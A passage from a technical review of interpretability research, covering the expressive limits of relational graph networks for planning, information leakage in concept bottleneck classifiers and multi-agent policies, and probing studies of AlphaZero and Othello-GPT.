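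Changing the predicates can matter as much as changing the network. A robot might have to reach a cell in a grid with obstacles. If every cell is an object and a predicate lists the adjacent cells, two variables are enough to measure the distance to the goal. If the objects are the coordinates, a move from (x, y) to (x′, y) involves three of them, and no single fact about the state contains all three. With coordinates as objects, the original network could compute only distances that ignore obstacles, and it solved 60% of the test grids. Storing pairs raised this to 81%, and adding the selected connections raised it to 100%. The grids had at most 32 cells, so the limit matters even in small problems.

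### Chen's counterexample

In the conflict counts, marking the goals removed all the conflicts listed for Blocks and Ferry. This is odd, because C2 can already express that a goal is unmet:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big(on_G(x,y) \wedge \neg on(x,y)\big).$$

Here on_G(x, y) means that x must end up on y. The formula has only two variables, so a network with the full power of C2 would need no extra marks. Chen's paper argues that relational graph neural networks don't have that power. Its counterexample is a domain with one predicate, q, and one action that can make any q fact true. Two instances share the objects a and b:

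| Instance | Starting facts | Goal | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q(a,a), q(b,b) | q(a,b), q(b,a) | 2 actions |
| 2 | q(a,b), q(b,a) | q(a,b), q(b,a) | 0 actions |

The formula, with q in place of "on", is true of the first instance and false of the second. Suppose the network starts with the same vector for a and b. In both instances, each object receives one message as the first argument of a q fact and one as the second, and likewise for the goal facts. All these messages come from identical vectors, so after every layer a and b share the same vector, which is also the same across the two instances. The formula compares q and q_G for the same two objects, but the network collects the two kinds of message separately and loses the information about whether they came from the same partner.

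Chen tested this with the network's public code, using 30 layers and vectors of 64 numbers. Across 100,000 random settings of the weights, the outputs for the two instances always differed by less than 1%. Chen then trained the network on only these two instances, whose correct answers are 2 and 0. Over 10,000 training steps, the average error never fell below 1. That is the lowest average error possible for a network that gives both instances the same answer, because its two errors add up to at least 2. Chen acknowledges that rounding errors keep these tests from being conclusive on their own, but the results agree with the argument above.

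The paper's title, *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning*, is broader than this result. The example shows that the networks can't learn some C2 features, but they can learn many others, such as the number of blocks above a target.

The earlier successes are also compatible with the counterexample. All the tasks in Ståhlberg and colleagues' 2021 study had a single goal condition. If the only goal is to put A on B, only A has to go on another object, and only B has to end up underneath one. After one layer, their vectors can identify them, and the network can check whether an "on" fact connects them. The confusion arises only when several goals leave it unclear which objects belong together. Half of each object's starting vector was also random in that study, so a and b would have started out different. (Chen's test randomized the network's weights, which are the same for every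 object.) In principle, random starting vectors can also help a network separate the ring from the triangles, but the poor results in Vacuum suggest that the trained networks made little use of this.

*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* is harder to reconcile with Chen's argument. Its networks started from zero vectors, and their input didn't mark which goals were already met, yet they solved all 26 test problems that required building several towers of blocks. One likely reason is that conflicts are rare. In the four-action version of Blocks, Drexler and colleagues found 27 conflicting pairs of states with different numbers of actions left, among about 110,000 distinct states. A policy also doesn't have to recognize the goal, because the test program stops it there.

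The closest thing to a reply is *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026), by Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, a group that includes two of the network's designers. They mark every goal condition as met or unmet and call this distinction crucial, because the network may be unable to compute it. They don't cite the 2025 paper, but they do cite a 2024 paper by Chen and two colleagues that contains the same counterexample. The marks separate Chen's two instances in the first layer, but they help only with comparisons between the state and the goal. If the right action depended on whether two ordinary relations hold between the same two objects, the counterexample would work again with the second relation in place of q_G.

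Chen recommends a different graph for planning networks, in which the link between two objects is labelled with every relation that holds between them. A message along that link can then depend on q and q_G together. The design works only for predicates with at most two arguments, and the paper doesn't test it.

### Search in place of a missing feature

Aichmüller and colleagues also reduce how much the network has to express. At each step, a short search explores the states ahead and keeps only those in which some fact becomes true for the first time in the search. The version used here ignores some differences between facts to save time. The policy then chooses one of these states and jumps to it without evaluating the states in between. They also give the network all the candidate states in one graph, with each state represented by the facts it adds or removes.

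Their results for three domains that need more than two variables help separate the effects of the two changes. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved.

| Version | Grid | Logistics | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions, new input | 24 | 70 | 54 |
| Search, old input | 100 | 0 | 26 |
| Search, new input | 100 | 97 | 100 |

Search alone was enough in Grid, but in Logistics it achieved nothing with the old input, where the network processes each candidate state separately. Aichmüller and colleagues tested the five best saved versions of each network and reported the best outcome, so the scores are somewhat inflated, but that can hardly explain differences this large. The policies also worked on much larger problems than those used in training. After training on at most 20 blocks, the full system solved all 90 block-stacking problems in a benchmark with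 up to 488 blocks.

Searching ahead made up for part of what the relational language couldn't express, as it did for the robot planner that lacked a predicate for matching screwdrivers to screws. Someone who examined only the network's features would miss the search's contribution to the system's decisions.

### One task or every task

These limits apply to rules that treat all objects alike or must work for any number of them. If a task has a fixed set of objects, a designer can name each one and write out the cases, as with "ancestor" in a family of five. Grundke and Röger make a similar point about Fast Downward, which translates one task at a time and so could replace "for all z" with a list of the task's objects, though this would make the rules longer.

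Naming the nodes also removes the difficulty with the ring and the triangles. Six numbered nodes have 15 possible links and so 32,768 possible graphs, and a table could record which of those graphs are connected. Ten nodes have 45 possible links, and the table would need about 35 trillion entries.

The SCoBots' objects have numbered slots, so the C2 theorem doesn't rule out any policy for them in a game with a fixed number of objects. Their selectors' abilities depend instead on the selectors' size and the situations in their training. For example, memorizing one Ms. Pac-Man maze would not help a selector in a new one.

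## Image classifiers and bottlenecked policies: information that passes around the named concepts

The planning networks failed on tasks that their relational language could not express. Networks that learn to compute named concepts can instead succeed at tasks for which those concepts contain too little information, because the numbers that represent the concepts also carry other information. Researchers call this leakage. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where a person can list the concepts, delete some and see whether accuracy falls as it should.

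### Three ways to train a bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck classifier, an encoder g turns an image x into concept values, such as 0.9 for "black wings", and a predictor f turns those values into an answer. Each training image is labelled with its true concepts c and true answer y. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train g and f, which go back to a 2020 paper by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues.

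| Training | What the encoder learns from | What the predictor learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | true concepts and answers |
| Sequential | true concepts | the finished encoder's values and the true answers |
| Joint | true concepts and answers | the encoder's values and the true answers |

Joint training minimizes one combined loss,

$$L = L_{answer}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L_{concept}\big(g(x),\, c\big),$$

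where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary classifier and its "concepts" can mean anything.

Designers also choose whether the predictor receives hard or soft concept values. Hard values are rounded to 0 or 1, so ten concepts carry at most ten bits. Soft values are probabilities such as 0.73, whose decimals can carry much more information.

### Two bits in one number

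Suppose the vocabulary has a single concept c, which is true half the time. The right answer is a different bit, m, which is missing from the vocabulary and independent of c. An encoder that can see both in the image might produce these values:

| Concept c | Missing bit m (the answer) | Soft value | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

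The rounded value always equals c, so concept accuracy is 100%. A predictor that answers 1 for soft values above 0.8 or between 0.2 and 0.5 also gets every answer right, although c contains no information about the answer. Rounding the values before they reach the predictor lowers its accuracy to 50%.

Correcting the concept has the same effect. If a person replaces 0.7 with the true value, 1, the predictor's answer changes from 0 to 1, which is wrong.

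Joint training favors this code because it lowers the total loss whenever λ is below 3. With the usual logarithmic loss, the values in the table give a concept loss of 0.23 per example, compared with zero for exact values, but they reduce the answer loss from 0.69, the loss for a coin-toss guess, to almost zero. A larger λ makes the encoder move the values closer together, but the code can still lower the total loss. With 0.99 and 0.97 in place of 0.9 and 0.7 (and 0.03 and 0.01 in place of 0.3 and 0.1), it does so until λ reaches about 34, provided the predictor can still distinguish the values. Parisini and colleagues found something similar in trained models, where stronger concept supervision reduced leakage but never to zero.

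Sequential training removes the incentive for leakage, since the encoder isn't trained on the answers, but leakage can still happen by accident. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) built a dataset much like the table, with points in four clusters on a plane, one for each combination of concept and answer. The concept is useless for predicting the answer. A network learned the concept by finding a line between the clusters. Clusters further from the line got more extreme values, so the four combinations ended up in the same order as in the table. A second classifier then predicted the answer with 85.6% accuracy from the soft values and 49.5% from the rounded values.

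A test with handwritten digits gave a similar but less clear result. A model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4", after the researchers had removed every 3 and 4 from the data. Both concepts were always false, yet accuracy was 67% with soft values, compared with about 50% with hard ones. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), which introduced the test, also found that adding more random concepts increased leakage.

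Rounding can discard useful information, because a soft value may reflect real uncertainty about a concept. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, one answer occurs exactly where the concept is ambiguous, so accurate prediction depends on the encoder's uncertainty. Hard values gave 51.9% accuracy on this dataset. The researchers then repeatedly switched off random parts of the encoder, rounded its output each time, and averaged the many rounded results. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, while accuracy on the four-cluster dataset stayed at chance.

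### Leakage and completeness as formulas

The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Write C_i for the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i for the learned value, X for the input and Y for the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga defines the two forms of leakage as

$$\text{task leakage:}\quad I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

$$\text{inter-concept leakage:}\quad I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

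A learned value has task leakage if it contains more information about the answer than the true concept does, and inter-concept leakage if it contains more information about another concept than the true concept does. In the two-bit example, the soft value contains one bit of information about the answer and the true concept contains none. If m were also a listed concept, the soft value would have inter-concept leakage too.

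The completeness condition from the first section concerns the vocabulary alone:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0.$$

In the two-bit example, the input adds a full bit, so the condition fails. Leakage is more likely when the vocabulary is incomplete, but it can also occur when the vocabulary is complete. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage also increases when the predictor is too simple for the task. In seven of nine comparisons, leakage was higher on tasks that a linear predictor could not solve from the true concepts than on tasks that it could. Designers often choose a linear predictor because people can read its weights, but the encoder may then do the missing computation and embed the result in the concept values.

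### Scores for leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned the first inequality into a score. For each concept, they compute

$$CTL_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat C_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y)}{H(Y)}\right),$$

where H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer, and then average over the concepts. The score is 0 without task leakage and 1 in the two-bit example. A similar score, ICL, covers inter-concept leakage.

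They tested the scores against interventions in which they replaced every learned concept value with the true one and measured how far accuracy fell short of what the true concepts allow. Two models trained to classify pictures of simple 3D shapes show why this test is necessary. Both had perfect concept and task accuracy, but after the replacement one still scored 100% and the other about 33%. Their training differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

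Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, had a lower correlation on every dataset, from −0.06 to 0.82. Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores outperform it on all eight, but in their table ICL does slightly worse on three.

Other measures miss some kinds of leakage. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, count only the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. That gives 50 percentage points in the two-bit example. But if the vocabulary is complete, that predictor may already reach 100% accuracy, and the measure is then zero for any model, including the shape classifier that fell to 33%. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are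 Foundation Models the Answer?*, start with the concepts least related to the answer and check whether their learned values predict it better than their true values do. Their linear classifier has a single threshold when there is only one value, so in the two-bit example it could reach at most 75% accuracy and would miss part of the leak. In models that learned their concepts from a vision-language model's labels, they also found that concept accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated.

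### Birds with most of their attributes missing

The standard test uses 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Researchers usually keep 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, which together determine the species. They can then make the vocabulary incomplete by deleting attributes.

Espinosa Zarlenga trained models with different numbers of attributes. Having fewer attributes reduced accuracy more under independent training, which allows little leakage, than under the other methods. With 22 attributes, the independent model identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, which adds 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 named ones, identified 73.3%. These extra numbers form a residual channel, a path for information that the concepts leave out.

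Parisini and colleagues measured leakage directly and found that it increased in 14 of 15 comparisons after they removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets. They also cite an earlier result for Concept Embedding Models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. These models identified birds about equally well with all the attributes and with 90% of them removed, so the concepts can hardly be what produces their accuracy.

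### Is some leakage harmless?

Parisini and colleagues regard leakage as a loss of interpretability. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover, so the model may encode information about spread in the value for tumor grade. A doctor can't see this, and correcting the grade would change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. They conclude that a task isn't suitable for a concept-based model if the vocabulary is incomplete and nobody can extend it.

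Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this would exclude most real tasks, and argues that some leakage is benign. The definition divides each concept's representation into a part C̄_i, which a person overwrites when correcting the concept, and a residual R_i. It has two conditions:

$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

$$\text{localization:}\quad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

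The first means that the residual contains everything about the answer that the concepts leave out. The second means that the part people can overwrite adds as much to the prediction as the true concept would, given the rest. (The subscript −i stands for all the other concepts.) Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both by adding a training loss that penalizes wrong answers given after every concept has been set to its true value.

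The hybrid model with 73.3% accuracy used this loss. Its concept predictions were about as good as the independent model's, and correcting its concepts improved its answers. Corrections had little effect on hybrid models trained without the loss. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. The hybrid and independent models shared an average of 4.31 of the five, nearly as many as two independent models trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without the loss, the overlap was 2.01.

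This is good evidence that the hybrid model uses the named concepts, but it doesn't show that the model uses little else. The hybrid model's accuracy at identifying birds was 26 percentage points higher than the independent model's, and the extra information most likely came through the 500 unnamed numbers. Even small weights on those numbers can add up to a large effect, and a small weight on a number that varies widely can matter more than a large weight on a probability.

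A model may also do well on an intervention test partly because it was trained for that test. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the same loss, treating 22 of its internal units as concepts without training them to predict those concepts. The network still learned to respond correctly when those units were overwritten. Parisini and colleagues also warn that, in Concept Embedding Models, more leakage can accompany better results after interventions.

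Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete vocabulary, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems wrong for a model with hard concepts, because its concept values completely determine its prediction, though not the correct answer. Such a model passes the equal-values test from the first section even when it misidentifies half the birds. The hybrid model can fail that test, because it can give different answers for two photographs with the same 22 attributes.

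### Corrections that make things worse

Later work by people from both sides narrowed the disagreement. Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, one of Parisini's coauthors, both co-wrote *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that a model can satisfy localization exactly and come arbitrarily close to satisfying sufficiency, yet its squared error can still grow by any amount after someone corrects its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because the predictor matters too.

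A simple example shows how correcting a concept can do harm. Suppose the residual channel records whether the missing bit m equals the *predicted* concept. The predictor can then work out m from the residual and the predicted concept, even when that concept is wrong. If a person corrects the concept but the residual stays the same, the predictor gets the wrong m. Unlike the example in the proof, this one doesn't satisfy localization.

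People also rarely correct every concept, so Verghese and colleagues tested the effect of partial corrections. They chose 80 sets of 50 bird attributes, trained three hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training loss, the models did slightly better once all 50 concepts were correct, but in 91.2% of the orders the average loss at some point rose above its level before any corrections. Adding a second training loss, which penalizes each correction that makes the answer worse, reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was small, with an average maximum of 0.0054 under the first training loss alone and 0.0004 under both. Task accuracy stayed near 78% throughout.

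Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to fix the cause by letting the residual change along with the concepts. Their model learns how the two vary together. If someone corrects the concepts to z_c, the expected residual moves from its original value μ_r to

$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(z_c - \mu_c),$$

where μ_c is the original concept prediction and the Σ terms are learned covariances. A residual that is unrelated to the concepts stays put. Marcou and colleagues report better accuracy than competing models on incomplete bird and animal tasks, with corrections that still help. The residual remains unnamed, so a person still can't tell what it contributed.

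### Robots playing tag with two relations missing

Policies can have residual channels too. BlendRL's neural policy, which sees the whole screen, is an extreme case. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tested a smaller channel in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a game of tag in which a team of robots defends a location against attackers.

The full vocabulary had five concepts: whether an opponent is within tagging range, the attackers' strategy, which opponent to pursue, and the relative angle and distance to each opponent. Some agents had only the first three, with or without a residual channel. The table shows how often the defenders won in simulation.

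| Defenders' policy | 2 against 2 | 3 against 3 | 5 against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five concepts, no residual | 83% | 74% | 78% |
| Three concepts and a residual | 51% | 55% | 32% |
| Three concepts, no residual | 23% | 27% | – |
| No concepts | 19% | 16% | 31% |

Without angle and distance, the win rate fell by more than half. In the smaller games, the residual channel made up for some of the loss, but results with it varied widely between training runs, and each entry had only two. All the agents observed everyone's position and orientation, so even those without concepts could have learned to compute the missing relations, but they mostly didn't. The named relations therefore seem to have given the network something useful to learn, as well as making it easier to read.

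The policies then controlled real robots, which moved differently from the simulated ones. The five-concept policy won 25% of its games, and 95% when a program corrected its concepts at every step. The policy with a residual won 10% without corrections and none with them. The program couldn't correct its angles and distances, because they weren't among its concepts. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the gap between 95% and zero is too large to be chance.

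Correcting only some of the concepts could also hurt performance. On the real robots, the policy won 80% of its games when only angle and distance were corrected, but 60% when range and target were corrected as well, a difference of four games in 20. This policy had no residual channel, so if the drop is real, it came from the policy responding badly to some combinations of corrected and uncorrected concepts.

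Zabounidis and colleagues tried to keep the residual from duplicating the concepts by removing correlations between the two. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also trains a residual to be uncorrelated with the concepts. But two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other once a third is taken into account. For example, the residual that records whether m equals the predicted concept is uncorrelated with that concept, yet the predictor needs both to find m.

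### Newer policies, with and without names

Few studies test policies for leakage directly. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a dissertation on teams of agents, replaced all the agents' concept estimates with the true values at every step. Average reward fell slightly, which the dissertation takes as a sign of a little leakage. The drop may have another cause, since a policy trained on estimates such as 0.9 may respond differently to an exact 1. Another dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), lists as an open question whether a bottleneck with more structure, such as a graph, would leak so much that it became pointless.

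Raman and colleagues' policies receive only true-or-false concepts, so when a concept is missing, the policy scores lower instead of getting the missing information through a hidden code. Some other recent systems avoid incomplete lists by not using a list of named concepts. *Prism* (2026) describes agents for the board game Go that assign each position to one of a fixed set of learned categories and choose their moves based on that category. A category has no decimal values that could carry extra information. When the researchers replaced an agent's moves with random legal ones in the 15.4% of positions assigned to one category, its win rate against the program GnuGo fell from 100% to 51.8%. The most common category covered 33% of positions, but the same change there lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points.

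However, the categories have no human names, so the test shows that a category matters but not what it means. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) trains agents that learn concepts without labels, then names each concept after the observed feature that depends on it most, such as an enemy or a teammate. Forcing a concept to stay on or off reduced the agents' performance, by amounts that varied widely between concepts. A name chosen this way describes a concept's strongest association and may leave out much of the information the concept carries, so assessing leakage in these systems means checking how well the names fit.

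### Why a subtraction cannot leak

A SCoBot computes its distance to a ladder by subtraction, and training cannot change that formula. Even if information about a wall would help the action selector, training could not make the formula return 15.3 instead of 15 whenever a wall was in the way. The selector receives the true value, so Ĉ = C and both sides of each leakage inequality are equal.

This protection covers only the parts of the system that people wrote. If a neural network detects the objects and is trained to increase reward, it could output a position half a pixel too far to the right whenever a wall is near, and the subtraction would preserve that shift. Training the detector separately, as Grandien and colleagues did, means that reward no longer encourages such shifts, though the four-cluster dataset shows that information can still get through by accident. GRAIL's learned relations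 can also leak information, but only what is contained in the offset to one object.

A fixed formula also doesn't stop an agent from using a true relation for something other than its obvious purpose. The Pong agent used the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball, even though every number in its vocabulary was correct and leakage scores would have been zero.

### From classifiers to agents

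The formulas apply to agents with little change, with the agent's action replacing the answer. The incentive to leak information is also the same wherever concept values are soft and the encoder learns partly from reward. Leakage may need less capacity in agents, because identifying one of 200 equally common species takes up to 7.6 bits, while choosing among six actions takes at most 2.6. Six distinguishable levels of a single soft value could carry that much.

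The size of the effect in agents is much harder to predict from the classifier results. A classifier has one right answer for each image, while an agent often has several equally good actions, so encoding a fact that the concepts leave out may add little reward. Rewards are also noisier than labels and arrive later, which could make a precise code harder to learn. But an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so a small error after a correction may disappear at the next step or lead the agent into situations it has never seen. The bird experiments can't distinguish these cases, because each photograph is a separate problem.

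Both direct tests on policies involved teams of agents in simple games. One found a slight loss of reward, while the other found that corrections failed completely. A more informative experiment would remove a known relation from a single agent's vocabulary, then compare soft values with rounded ones. If the agent's score recovered with soft values but collapsed again with rounded ones, the soft values of the remaining relations would probably be carrying information about the missing one. Training a second agent on rounded values from the start would help rule out that the first agent had simply never learned to use them.

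## Chess, Othello and Sokoban: looking inside agents that were given no vocabulary

The bird classifiers and the tag-playing robots had a layer reserved for named concepts. Most game-playing networks have no such layer, so researchers have to search for human concepts in them after training. They have done this with three systems that were not given a list of relations such as "attacks" or "is next to": the chess program AlphaZero, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and an agent that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

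### Reading a concept and changing it

For each input, every unit in a network produces a number called its activation. A *probe* is a small separate model that predicts a human concept from those numbers. To build one for "the king is in check", researchers label thousands of positions, record the network's activations in each, fit the probe to these examples and test it on new positions. The network doesn't change. Most researchers prefer linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations, because a more powerful probe might learn to compute the concept itself.

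A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a Pong agent stores the ball's height in one unit and the opponent's height in another, and moves its paddle according to the second unit alone. A probe could read the ball's height perfectly from the first unit, although erasing that unit wouldn't change a single move. The probe doesn't even need the first unit. The two heights have a correlation of 99.6% in ordinary play, so the opponent's height predicts the ball's with an r² of 0.996² ≈ 0.99. (The measure r² is the share of a quantity's variation that a prediction accounts for.)

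Probe scores are also hard to judge on their own. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do with the whole input. The range between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers this share of it:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

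In one test, Garg probed a network that combines the results of several studies. On a different kind of data, the probe's r² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which alone doesn't show that the network represented the quantity less well. The new data also contained less information about the quantity, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers can intervene on its activations. They often add the probe's own weights w, multiplied by some strength α, to the activations z:

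$$z' = z + \alpha w.$$

If the network then behaves as though the concept had changed, it uses whatever that direction encodes, though this may not be the concept people named it after. In the Pong example, a probe for the ball's height might be reading the opponent's unit instead, and pushing the activations in that direction would still move the paddle as expected. A strong push can also produce activations that never occur in play, and the network's response to those may be a poor guide to its normal behavior.

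### AlphaZero and the concepts of chess players

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network estimates the result of the game and how promising each move is, and a search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead. The network's input shows where each piece stands, but not which pieces attack or defend one another.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied AlphaZero's network without its search. They took some of their concepts from the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate positions, and wrote programs to compute 116 more. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during its training. They also probed the raw input and an untrained network,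 to check that the concepts couldn't already be read from those.

Many concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier and longer version of the study, reports that the probe for Stockfish's overall score reached an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer. This was striking for a network that had never seen human play, but an r² of 0.75 still means a typical error of √0.25, or half the standard deviation of the score.

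McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's error was largest. In 12 of them, the probe favored White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search will play out the exchange, but AlphaZero's network apparently has to look ahead a little by itself.

A few concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same color of square as a bishop, were never easy to read from the network. The network may still have represented them, since the probes could use only a small part of each layer and may have missed information spread over many squares. Stockfish's measure of threats was readable for a while, then became less so as AlphaZero grew stronger. The network may have started to evaluate threats differently, or to store them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

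These scores measure how well the network predicts the concepts. To find out how much of the network's evaluation the concepts explain, McGrath and colleagues used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. When they used only the differences in piece counts, the weights settled close to the values in chess textbooks, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. When they used six of Stockfish's broader concepts, material became important first, and king safety and mobility became important later in training. Stockfish's "imbalance" score had almost no weight in the end, although probes could read it from the early layers. This information may be present in the network but have no direct role in the evaluation.

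None of this explains how AlphaZero chooses a move. Most probe scores stopped rising around the tenth layer, so the other ten layers were either selecting moves or computing something that wasn't on the list. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without using human concepts, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. They made no interventions. In the 2021 version, they note that chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. If a queen is shielding its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check.

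*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divide in another strong chess network. The researchers could read concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy from early layers, but only 50% to 65% from deeper ones. For a yes-or-no concept that is true half the time, 50% is no better than guessing. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions that one component of a small network called Maia-3 helps suppress "aimless" knight moves. A chess player can understand that idea, but few designers would think to include it in a vocabulary.

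### Chess concepts without names

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't already have, so they couldn't begin with labeled examples. They began with AlphaZero's search, which compares many possible continuations. Take the continuation it prefers and a worse one, and let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of each. The method looks for a vector v with as few large entries as possible such that

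$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The vector then stands for something the better plan has more of. A vector of zeros satisfies this condition as written, so the method also needs some minimum difference. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of these vectors apply to only one position or describe something every player knows, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if the earlier version learned more from its positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

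The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's own games, and then from patterns in human games. They kept the vector if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors. "Novel" here means that recorded human games represent the concept poorly, and some player may still have thought of it.

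Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts without being told what they were. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

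Together, they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with three concepts level and two lower, the usual calculation gives at least 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors, not seven, though it is still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

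It is less certain what the grandmasters learned. A puzzle counted as solved if the answer matched AlphaZero's move, and no comparison group studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, so the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think players at this level are less susceptible because they routinely look for unusual ideas.

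One concept shows how hard it can be to turn such a vector into words. In the first of two puzzles, White moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. In the second, White slowly regroups and then gives up a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, but say it isn't clear exactly what the two plans have in common. AlphaZero computes the concept from the positions of the pieces, so it can be defined from facts that chess players have always had, but they lack a short description of it. The study doesn't measure how many of AlphaZero's moves depend on the concept.

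### Othello: from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours"

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. *Emergent World Representations (2022)* introduced Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves from written sequences of earlier moves. Its training data didn't include the board or the rules. Othello-GPT isn't a reinforcement learning agent and wasn't trained to win, but it allows an unusually clear test of a vocabulary because a few words can describe the board completely.

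The original study used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but probes with an extra nonlinear layer had error rates as low as about 2%. This left open whether the network or the probe had computed the board state, a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises in its summary of the case. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the same kind of probe failed on an untrained network, so training must have made the board easier to read.

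Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, solved the problem by relabelling each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe was almost perfect. The last column of the table applies Garg's formula with a floor of 61.8% and a ceiling of 100%. The floor is the accuracy of always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game, and the ceiling is 100% because the moves determine the board.

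| Probe | Best accuracy | Error rate | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% | 25.0% | 35% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% | 1.3% | 97% |
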